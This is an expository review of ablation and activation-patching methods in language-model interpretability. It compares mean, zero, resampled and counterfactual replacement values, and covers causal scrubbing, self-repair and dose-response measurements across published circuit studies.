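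Heimersheim and Janiak used donor prompts with different argument names but the same layout. Like Wang and colleagues, they were asking how the model picks the right name, not how it knows that a name is due. They tested the circuit by resampling the outputs of all other heads. Miller and colleagues report that it scored 58%, slightly better than the intact model. In their own summary, Heimersheim and Janiak wrote more cautiously that the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance.

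The re-test changed both the unit and the baseline:

- Resampling connections instead of whole heads lowered the score considerably.
- Using means for those connections raised it again.
- Limiting the circuit to the token positions in its description lowered the score sharply, whether Miller and colleagues ablated heads or connections.

The token-position result probably reflects a real property of the circuit. If a circuit fails when its heads can work only at the listed positions, the heads do something important elsewhere and the description is incomplete. The gap between means and resampled values is weaker evidence about the circuit, because the score counts only the model's top choice. One donor prompt can make an answer wrong by raising its own argument name to the top. A mean spreads the same effect over many names, so none is likely to rank first.

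A team at Google DeepMind studied how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, using the names of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. The team used resample ablation to find the attention heads that affect the answer, replacing their outputs with outputs from prompts about an athlete in a different sport. It used mean ablation to check that certain layers were unimportant. For example, mean-ablating every attention layer after the first two made the athlete's sport only slightly harder to read from the model's internal state.

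Miller and colleagues ablated every connection outside the resulting circuit. The circuit did far better with mean values than with resampled values, which gave 0% accuracy. When they ablated the whole model, including the circuit, accuracy was about 33% with means and again 0% with resampled values.

Guessing among three sports would give 33%, so the means had removed the information about the athlete and put little in its place. The resampled values came from an athlete who always played a different sport, so they supplied a wrong answer. A circuit passes the mean-ablation test if it does better than guessing. To pass the resample-ablation test, its contribution has to outweigh everything the rest of the network now contributes towards another sport. The 0% shows that this circuit couldn't do that, but it doesn't show that the circuit carries no information about the right sport.

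Google DeepMind's main claim also held. The team wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not to list every component involved, and ablating the circuit itself destroyed the model's performance under both rules.

### A circuit known in advance

Nobody knows the true circuit for name completion, so a low score could mean that the proposed circuit is wrong or that the test is flawed. The true circuits in Tracr models are known, because a compiler builds the models' weights from a short program instead of training them. Conmy and colleagues used two of these models to evaluate three algorithms that search for circuits automatically, and none fully recovered the known circuits.

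One of the two models outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5. This requires each character's position, and one connection from the input to an attention head carries only that information. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling the connection from another prompt changes nothing, but zeroing it removes the position information and breaks the model.

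Conmy and colleagues defined the true circuit as the connections that matter under zero ablation, but their algorithms searched for it using resample ablation. The algorithms therefore scored lower for leaving out connections that resample ablation could not have shown to be important. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation to define the true circuit, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

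They also changed two of the algorithms to ablate connections instead of whole components, so the improvement in those two had more than one cause. The third algorithm, ACDC, already ablated connections, so its improvement came from the change in the definition alone.

Miller and colleagues concluded that "the ablation partly determines the task". No circuit is correct for a set of prompts until somebody decides, for example, whether to include the mechanism that tracks position. They warned that scoring a search algorithm by its overlap with a published circuit can mislead if the two used different ablations.

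The argument that different ablations define different tasks is right about the choice between removing shared information and keeping it, and the Tracr example is hard to dispute because the program is known. The argument is less convincing for the other discrepancies in the re-tests. Using four reference prompts instead of a hundred gives a poorer estimate of the same mean and leaves the task unchanged. Averaging percentages instead of logit differences changes only the arithmetic. The choice between ablating heads and ablating connections has a correct answer, which Miller and colleagues give themselves when they say that a circuit described as a set of connections needs a test that ablates connections.

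Their advice about zero ablation also seems too narrow. They suggest it for anyone who wants the name-completion circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name. As the table of signals shows, a mean over general text would also remove that information, but would keep the constants that later layers rely on.

### The dispute over mean ablation

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) make the best-known case against mean ablation in *Causal scrubbing*, which proposes testing explanations of a network by resampling. They raise the same three objections to both mean and zero ablation.

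The first is that a mean may be unlike any value that the component produces, as in the squaring network.

They also argue that such a value can distort the measured performance in either direction. Suppose that setting a certain component to its mean always raises a network's predictions by 2, and that the component is irrelevant to the inputs under study. Ablating it will make the network look perfect if the predictions were 2 too low, and will double the error if they were 2 too high.

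The third objection is that a network may depend on the variation that a mean removes. Chan and colleagues imagine a network, trained with dropout, that normally uses modules 1 and 2. If module 2 outputs zero, its mean output, the network uses module 3 instead and does almost as well. Mean ablation therefore makes module 2 look irrelevant, although the intact network uses it on every input. Resampling makes the network rely on a wrong value from module 2, and performance falls.

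In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) reply to each point. They trained models in which most weights are zero and extracted circuits for 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that performed well with every other node fixed at its mean over the training data.

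They answer the first objection by arguing that an unnatural value matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes, and that it would then hurt performance much more often than help. They reply to the second that unpredictable effects should make circuits look worse on average, so the test is unlikely to overrate them. Both replies are reasonable for a circuit found by hand. But a search algorithm tries a huge number of combinations and keeps those that perform well, so it can find the rare cases in which an unnatural state helps.

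*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 replication, shows that this can happen. The researcher invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about a man with "is". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", had about 10 nodes.

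In another experiment, the researcher searched for circuits using only sentences that named one man and one woman, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Many of the circuits gave the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second person named, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The intact model was right on 81% of the same-gender sentences, so it must have been choosing the pronoun in some other way.

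The replication used zeros because they usually gave smaller circuits than means did, though the researcher later suggested that means might have been more faithful. So it isn't direct evidence against Gao and colleagues' method. But a commenter on the post reported similar problems in other networks and thought that means were vulnerable too, since a search can choose ablated nodes whose effects cancel out. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, so that the circuit has to work whether or not those nodes are present.

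Zeroing most of the network inflated the circuit's measured performance, partly because the last rescaling step then amplified the circuit's output. When the researcher fixed the scale at its value in the intact run, the circuits found by the search had to be much larger to reach the same performance.

Gao and colleagues respond to the third objection that they also ablated the circuits, which severely harmed performance. They accept that this check reduces the problem without eliminating it. It wouldn't help at all in Chan and colleagues' own example. There, a circuit of modules 1 and 3 passes the sufficiency test when module 2 is set to its mean. Ablating modules 1 and 3 then destroys performance because the network can't work without module 1. The circuit passes both tests even though it omits module 2, which the intact network uses, and includes module 3, which the intact network doesn't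 use.

In that example, mean ablation correctly shows how well the network could perform without module 2, but it is misleading about what the intact network does.

Resampling can also create combinations that never occur, as it did in the agreement network. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples in which a false explanation passes because resampling improves the network's performance on some inputs and worsens it on others, so the average doesn't change.

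Gao and colleagues also argue for mean ablation. In one of their tasks, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair share a variable name, which differs only between pairs. Replacing outputs with those from the other prompt leaves the name in place, so the test does not detect the part of the circuit that copies it. In early experiments, this kind of replacement made it much easier to get good scores, but the circuits were unsatisfying.

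This argument is really about the reference set. A mean over the two prompts in a pair would also keep the variable name, and resampling from unrelated code would remove it. The choice of prompts and the choice between a mean and a single donor are separate decisions:

| | Prompts that share the task's template | General text |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean** | Keeps what the template fixes and adds little | Keeps only what is common to most text and adds little |
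| **One donor prompt** | Keeps what the template fixes and adds another prompt's answer | Keeps only what is common to most text and adds unrelated content |

Wang and colleagues' 87% belongs in the top left of the table, and the 0% for the sports circuit in the bottom left. Gao and colleagues' main results are in the top right. They also tried the bottom right, replacing nodes outside the circuit with values drawn from the training data, and found this test much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Some of the difficulty probably comes from spoofing by the unrelated content, and some may come from real dependence on nodes that looked irrelevant under mean ablation. Gao and colleagues didn't separate these two causes. They expect that full confidence in a circuit will eventually require some form of causal scrubbing.

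## Matched donor prompts and added noise

A donor prompt brings its own content into the network, as the athletes from other sports did in the test of the sports circuit. Counterfactual ablation limits that content by using a near-copy of the original prompt as the donor. Many papers call this activation patching, though the name also covers swapping activations between unrelated prompts.

### Building a pair

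To find where a language model recalls the location of a landmark, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". With invented numbers, the experiment goes like this:

1. Run the network on the donor prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save the output of one MLP layer at the last token of "Louvre". The logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is −4.
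2. Run the network on the original prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The logit difference is 4.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite that layer's output at the last token of "Colosseum" with the saved one. The later layers recompute, and the logit difference is now 1.

The outputs of the two intact runs differ by 8, and the replacement moved the network's output 3 of those 8 towards the donor's answer, so the effect is 3/8, or about 38%. As *PatchLens* (2026) notes, researchers normally repeat this across many layers, token positions and prompt pairs.

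Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, built pairs for ten tasks, including these:

| Original prompt | Change in the donor prompt | Change in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The keys on the cabinet | "keys" becomes "key" | "are" becomes "is" |
| France, whose capital, | "France" becomes "Italy" | "Paris" becomes "Rome" |
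| The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 | "1842" becomes "1801" | A number above 42 becomes a number above 1 |

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, because an extra token misaligns every later position, as in the earlier example with the word "not". Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, excluded every pair with unequal lengths. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) used prompts of different lengths and aligned positions in the model's response instead. These language models process tokens from left to right, so the values at every position before the first changed token are identical in both runs. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) leaves those positions out, since replacing a value with itself has no effect.

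The network also has to respond differently to the two prompts. Liu and Chen kept only pairs that the model answered correctly with an absolute logit difference greater than 1. GPT-2 small got both versions right on just 3% of Han and colleagues' formal reasoning pairs, where guessing would give 25%. It mostly ranked the same answer higher for both versions, which leaves no difference in behaviour to trace.

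### What matching holds fixed

Suppose the component's output on the Colosseum prompt is $s + d$, where $s$ is what it writes for both prompts, such as signals that the text is in English and that the next words should name a place, and $d$ is what it writes only for the Colosseum. On the Louvre prompt it writes $s + d'$. The replacement therefore changes the output by $d' - d$ and leaves $s$ in place. Zero ablation would also remove $s$, and a random donor, such as a line from a recipe, would replace $s$ with something that doesn't fit the sentence.

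A matched donor is less likely to insert conflicting information because later layers still receive an output suited to an English sentence about a landmark. The one contradiction is that this component now indicates the Louvre while the others still indicate the Colosseum.

Grant and colleagues prove that mixing coordinates from two real states can produce an unnatural one for almost any shape of natural distribution, not just the circle described earlier. The exception is a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. Hanna and colleagues' claim that taking activations from another example avoids the off-distribution problem therefore seems too strong. Matching should bring the two states closer together, which makes the problem smaller, but it can't guarantee a natural combination.

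Prompts with matched wording can also differ in associations other than the one being studied. The Louvre is a museum and the Colosseum is an amphitheatre, so a component that responds to museums would show an effect even if it carried no information about cities. Diehl and Perry found a similar problem in medicine, with large differences between control groups that they had matched on the obvious factors. Interpretability researchers can address the problem more easily by using many pairs, including some with the Eiffel Tower, which is in Paris like the Louvre but isn't a museum.

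### The choice of detail

The choice of donor prompt determines which part of the computation an experiment can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence to find where the model represents the language, and replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre to find where it processes the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would show where the model selects which fact to recall.

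Information that the two prompts share stays in the network. In the war example, both years are in the 1800s, so a component that carries only the century will appear to do nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar case with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts won't reveal a component that signals that the answer is a country, because its output is the same for both.

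The choice of donor prompt can have a large effect on a published circuit. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) first changed only the second mention of the repeated name in the name-completion task. This missed most of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every method they tried found all three.

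*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of donor prompt for multiple-choice questions, one that changes the letter of the correct option and one that changes its content. Choosing an answer and finding its letter are different steps, so neither donor is the single correct choice.

Researchers who use a benchmark may not have to make this judgement themselves. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the MIB benchmark, which assigns each prompt a fixed counterfactual so that every entrant faces the same test. This makes the scores comparable, but they all depend on what those counterfactuals change. For a researcher working alone, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes while exploring and, to confirm a circuit, a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

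### Inserting corrupted values and restoring clean ones

The Colosseum example puts a donor's output into an otherwise intact run. Researchers can also do the reverse by running the network on the donor prompt, usually called the corrupted prompt, and restoring one component's output from the original, or clean, prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction noising and the second denoising, even when researchers add no noise.

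The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose two networks each have a component C that produces the right answer by combining signals from A and B. C needs both signals in the first network, but either one is enough in the second.

| Intervention | C needs both A and B | C needs only A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Insert A's corrupted output into the clean run | The behaviour breaks | Nothing changes |
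| Restore A's clean output in the corrupted run | Nothing changes | The behaviour returns |

In the second network, A and B are redundant. Inserting a corrupted value into either one alone leaves the behaviour unchanged because the other still supplies the answer. A researcher who ablates one component at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, and no choice of donor prompt fixes this. Restoring A, however, brings the behaviour back and reveals its role.

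Restoration can also miss components that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", because that output already reflects the neuron's inputs in the clean run. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. Inserting corrupted values into the clean run identifies both the head and the neuron.

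Restoration is therefore easier to pass than the sufficiency tests described earlier, because it supplies an output computed with the rest of the network intact. In those tests, the circuit must recompute its outputs while the rest of the network is ablated.

Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that the logit difference can mislead in this direction, because the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one. In the invented example, the corrupted run's logit difference was −4. A replacement that broke the network, so that "Rome" and "Paris" got equal logits, would move this to 0, halfway to the clean value of 4, and would look like a 50% recovery. Checking each logit separately would expose the mistake.

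### From noise to token swaps

Causal tracing was an influential early use of restoration. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the corrupted run by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, rather than using a donor prompt. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. Over 1,000 facts, it lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the internal state at layer 15 for the subject's last token regained 8.7 points. Restoring an MLP contribution at that token regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, and they proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall the fact at that token.

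The pattern was similar when the noise was shaped to match the real spread of token vectors, and when an extra token after the subject was also corrupted. But both checks still used noise, so they couldn't show what would happen with a meaningful alternative.

Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts and compared adding noise with swapping in a similar subject of the same token length. Restoring five adjacent MLP layers at the subject's last token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but that peak hardly stood out with swaps. Across several window sizes, the highest value was two to five times higher with noise.

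Swaps weakened the case for particular layers but strengthened the case for the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at that token by the total at the subject's middle tokens. Measured by probability, the ratio was 1.74 with noise and 4.33 with swaps. Measured by logit difference, it was 0.77 with noise and 1.22 with swaps. Li and Janson's fitted constants had pointed towards the earlier subject tokens instead, so the original claim about token position is still unsettled.

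The name-completion task gives some idea of why noise and swaps differ. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name give it 58% of their attention on average. When a swap reverses the two names' roles, the heads attend to the new right answer in the same way. With noise, they give 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that steer the copying heads away from the wrong name, the logit difference recovered fully after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only to 0.49 after noise.

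The noise had evidently disrupted more than the information under study. If something else is broken in such a run, a head may fail to restore the behaviour for that reason and score too low. Noise also made one early head look harmful, although other evidence shows that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the head malfunctions because it reads the noisy token vectors directly.

"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" calls its evidence tentative and doesn't claim that the results from noise are illusory. In GPT-J, swaps gave sharper peaks than noise on some arithmetic tasks. Two heads in the name-completion circuit work against the right answer, so restoring them should lower its probability. After a swap, that probability was already down to 0.03, which left almost no room for it to fall, and the probability measure missed one of the two heads. After noise,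 the probability was 0.13, and the measure detected both. The logit difference has no floor and detected both heads with either method.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, and noise when no similar subject has the same number of tokens. Li and Janson point out that many behaviours have no suitable donor. A long mathematical argument, for example, has no obvious near-copy that differs in one detail and still makes sense.

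### Causal scrubbing

In counterfactual ablation, the donor differs from the original in the detail that matters, and the researcher expects the swap to damage the behaviour. *Causal scrubbing* uses donors that match the original in whatever the hypothesis says matters and can differ in everything else, so the behaviour should stay the same if the hypothesis is right.

The method needs a precise hypothesis. Suppose a network receives three numbers and should output "true" if the first or second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines their results. The third number and component C don't matter. The test then goes as follows:

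1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7). The right output is "true".
2. Start at the output and work backwards. D should represent "true", so draw another input for which that holds, say (8, 0, 4). For C, draw any input at all.
3. Work out what D receives. On (8, 0, 4), A should report "yes" and B should report "no". Draw a new input for A whose first number is greater than 3, and another for B whose second number isn't.
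4. Replace whatever the hypothesis calls irrelevant to A and B. A keeps the first number of its new input, and its other two numbers come from a random input.
5. Let the network compute its output from this patchwork, and score it against the right answer for the reference input.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs, and compare the average score with the intact network's.

If the hypothesis is right, none of these swaps should affect the score. But some draws will give A a 4. If A really checks whether the first number is greater than 5, it will then output "no", D will output "false", and the score will fall.

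The hypothesis determines which donors are allowed, so the researcher doesn't have to build each one by hand. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass. The method's developers tested it on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Swaps permitted by a claim about which three heads matter and what each one checks preserved 93% of performance, on a scale where shuffled labels would score 0%. Adding claims about how the heads obtain their information lowered this to 72%, and a single run could then combine pieces of up to 51 different inputs. In a study of induction, swaps under the first hypothesis preserved 35% of performance, and those under a version that let information travel along more paths preserved 86%.

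These percentages alone therefore can't rank hypotheses, because a vague hypothesis may score well by making few claims that could fail. The test also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If every prompt with a French subject were also about food, a food detector would pass as a detector of French subjects. The test can run out of donors too, because a hypothesis that depends on particular names at several positions might match only one text in a large collection.

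### Steering towards the wrong answer

Han and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of counterfactual, mean and zero ablation on larger models. They asked whether language models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, as the human brain appears to use separate networks. They built matched pairs of prompts, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", for 46 tasks and tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

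For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest estimated importance. They then ran a different task with those neurons set to their values on that task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

They repeated the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using means and zeros as baselines. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first on other tasks in the neurons' own domain and then on tasks in the other three domains.

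| Neurons from | Counterfactual: own / other | Mean: own / other | Zero: own / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The main conclusion held under every ablation rule, because ablating a domain's neurons always did more damage within that domain than outside it. The amount of damage varied, with counterfactual ablation doing roughly two to eight times as much within a domain as the other rules. The ranking of domains also varied. Formal reasoning neurons had the largest effect on their own domain under counterfactual and mean ablation, but language neurons did under zero ablation.

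Han and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the alternative values, which push the model towards a wrong answer instead of only removing information. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits, with 2 from the selected neurons and 1 from the rest of the network. If the neurons' average contribution is 0, mean ablation reduces the lead to 1 and the model still answers correctly. If they contribute −2 on the alternative prompt, counterfactual ablation reduces the lead to −1 and the model answers incorrectly. In a trial, the mean would be like a placebo and the counterfactual like a drug with the opposite effect. Both comparisons are informative, but the second does not measure the benefit of treatment over no treatment.

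How the neurons were selected probably added to the difference. The importance estimate multiplies how much a neuron's value changes between the two prompts of a pair by how strongly that neuron affects the answer, so it favours neurons for which this kind of swap does the most damage.

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Averaged over the six models, ablating its neurons did more damage within the domain than outside it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

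Han and colleagues preferred counterfactual ablation because of an argument by Hanna and colleagues (*Computational Linguistics*, 2026) that ablating with zeros, and to a lesser extent with means, can create unnatural states.

They apply this to an earlier study in which AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a language network inside language models. AlKhamissi's team selected the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, zeroed them, and found that performance fell. But some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and selecting for large differences will tend to pick them. Even storing these neurons' values less precisely can ruin a model. Performance could therefore have fallen because zeroing disturbed these outliers, whether or not they are involved in language.

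Zeroing doesn't always cause such general damage, since in Qwen2.5-32B it lowered scores in the other domains by no more than 0.7 points. It may still have done so in the earlier study, because Han and colleagues selected their neurons by estimated effect on the answer and not by difference in activity alone. Replacing the activations of the earlier study's neurons with their means would be a more direct check.

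## When other components appear to compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three heads that copy the right name to the output in GPT-2 small, the network could still complete the sentence. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started copying the name instead. Researchers call this self-repair, where later components change their outputs after an ablation and partly restore the behaviour. Self-repair makes the ablated component look less important than it is, which is the opposite of spoofing's effect.

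Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair using a component's direct effect, which is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct token:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. This value is negative when the ablation mostly damages later components, so spoofing and self-repair in the same run can offset each other in this measure.

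### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and copy suppression

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation here too. They identified eight backup heads and guessed that training with dropout had made the network robust to missing parts.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They ablated one layer at a time by resampling from 15 other factual prompts. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token and now lowered it less.

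McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) mostly used mean ablation in *Copy Suppression* and traced part of the apparent compensation, or self-repair, in GPT-2 small to head L10H7. This head lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers may predict "love" again, and the head lowers its logit. In name completion, it lowers the logit of the correct name. Ablating the copying heads removes the prediction, so L10H7 has much less to suppress and the logit recovers. L10H7 and one similar head accounted for 39% of the self-repair on this task. The backup heads work differently: they attend less to a name while the copying heads are copying it.

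Rushing and Nanda resampled single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete and very noisy. A model could barely compensate for a head on one token and overcompensate for the same head on another. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda found that the final rescaling step is one cause of this apparent compensation. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so rescaling amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 20, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and rescaling amplifies everything else by 2%. The logit then falls by only about 0.11. They roughly estimate that this amplification offsets 30% of a head's direct effect. The amplification also depends on the ablation rule. Among the tokens where one head mattered most, it occurred on 91%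 with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing a helpful head sometimes raised the logit of the correct token.

They don't think self-repair ruins the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so most of those few would still stand out even if ablation understated their effects. Borderline components are more likely to be missed.

### Cancellation and backup

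Full ablation can give the same result in two very different networks. In two invented examples, an early component normally adds 10 to a logit. In the first network, a later component always cancels 70% of the early component's output. In the second, the later component is a backup that adds 7 only if the early component's output falls below 4.

| First component | Cancelling network: later component | Cancelling network: total | Backup network: later component | Backup network: total |
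|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (intact) | −7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 (ablated) | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

In both networks, ablating the first component lowers the total by 3 and raises the later component's contribution by 7. In the cancelling network, the drop of 3 correctly measures how much the output depends on the first component. In the backup network, it understates the first component's role, because that component supplies the entire total of 10 before ablation.

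A researcher could tell these two networks apart from the intact run, because the later component outputs −7 in one and 0 in the other. But neither the intact run nor the ablation would separate the switch from a gradual backup that adds 7 minus 0.7 times the first component's output, since both add 0 in the intact run and 7 after the ablation. They differ only when the first component's output is between its intact and ablated values. If it is 5, for example, the gradual backup adds 3.5 and the switch adds nothing.

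### Replacement values as doses

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested these intermediate values in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's values with those from the partner prompt removed 53 to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers.

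Write $a(x)$ for a core neuron's value on one prompt and $a(x')$ for its value on the partner. The midpoint and the contrast are

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \text{contrast} = a(x') - a(x)$$

and the dose of any replacement value $v$ is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\text{contrast}}$$

The intact value has a dose of +1, the partner's value −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither answer, 0.

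Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4 and the contrast is −4. Its mean over the reference set is 5. On the true statement, the doses are:

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact run) | 6 | +1 |
| Mean | 5 | +0.5 |
| Resampled from another true statement | 7 | +1.5 |
| Resampled from another false statement | 3 | −0.5 |
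| Partner's value | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Zero ablation therefore removes the signal for "true" and inserts a signal for "false" twice as strong as the partner's own. The doses also change from pair to pair. If the neuron's values were 4.5 and 3.5, the midpoint would still be 4, but zero ablation would give a dose of −8 and mean ablation a dose of +2. The +2 dose would strengthen the signal that ablation was supposed to remove. In the real data, doses under mean ablation reached 5.1 in absolute value.

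Investigators in medical dose-finding trials have a similar problem. Comparing one dose with a placebo can't show whether half the dose would work half as well or not at all, so they give different groups different doses. They also have to know how much each patient is getting, because the same tablet is a larger dose per kilogram for a child than for an adult. Similarly, the same replacement value is a larger dose for a pair with a small contrast. A single ablation at an unmeasured dose can't show whether a later component responds in proportion to the dose or switches on at a threshold.

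### A nearly linear response

To measure a later component's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

1. Set the core to that dose on the original prompt.
2. Run the partner prompt with its core set equally far from the midpoint on the other side, and save the later component's value.
3. Insert the saved value into the original run and record how much the margin for the right answer falls.

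The fall is the component's contribution, $E$. A negative $E$ means that the component was pushing against the right answer. For doses between −1 and +1, they found that

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

At a dose of 0, the core has the same value on both prompts, so "own" is what the component contributes using information from outside the core. The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the core's signal affects the answer through this component. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

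One counterweight neuron in Mistral has an "own" value of about −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 at a dose of 0, and it has almost no effect at −1. A researcher who saw only the intact run and the run at −1 might conclude that the neuron had compensated by adding 0.8 to the margin, when it had only stopped lowering it.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that the core could influence, mostly single MLP neurons. Of these, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. They describe these 68 as following the law, but they counted them by testing the slope, not whether the response is a straight line.

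To test whether responses follow a straight line, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then checked it at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 91% of the variance at the new doses in Llama, 90% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral. The median error was about 9% of a component's range. Interpolating between the measured doses was even more accurate, so the true responses curve slightly. Beyond −1 the responses level off, and the law no longer holds.

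This is good evidence against a sharp switch in most of these components. The models not yet trained to follow instructions showed the same response, and the final rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the components checked. That doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping in an opposite value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting a head's output does.

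### The name-completion heads again

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on heads that other researchers had chosen. In GPT-2 small, they paired each name-completion sentence with a copy that swapped the two names, and applied doses to two of the three copying heads. Ten other heads from the published work sit in later layers, so the doses can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the backup heads. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next steepest.

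Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third head's response was curved, but became nearly straight when the researchers also applied doses to L10H7. The count of seven depends somewhat on how the test is set up. Leaving the intact run out of the fit makes two of the reachable heads fail, and using a different reference makes all ten pass.

These results fit McDougall and colleagues' account of the backup heads. If a head pays less attention to a name the more strongly another head copies it, this suppression is already present in the intact run, and ablating the other head removes it. The network doesn't need a mechanism for detecting damage. Oskin's finding that most of the push on a logit cancels out also suggests that the intact network contains plenty of opposing effects that ablation could release.

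### How much an ablation releases

On this account, measured self-repair depends partly on a dose the researcher didn't choose. For the Mistral neuron, a dose of +0.5 would release 0.2 of its opposition, and −0.5 would release 0.6. Resampling from an equal mix of true and false statements gives doses near +1 about half the time and near −1 otherwise, so the apparent repair would vary widely between donors. This may explain some of the noise in earlier studies.

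The problem is smaller for averages over balanced data. An ordinary ablation puts the same value into both prompts of a pair, and a value with a dose of +0.5 on one has a dose of −0.5 on the other. The average dose is therefore always 0, so every fixed replacement releases the same amount on average as long as the response is linear. The choice of value still matters for single prompts, unbalanced sets of prompts and doses outside the linear range. Such doses are common. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for mean ablation of the two copying heads in GPT-2 small, 8% of pairs fell outside the range for one head and 40% for the other.

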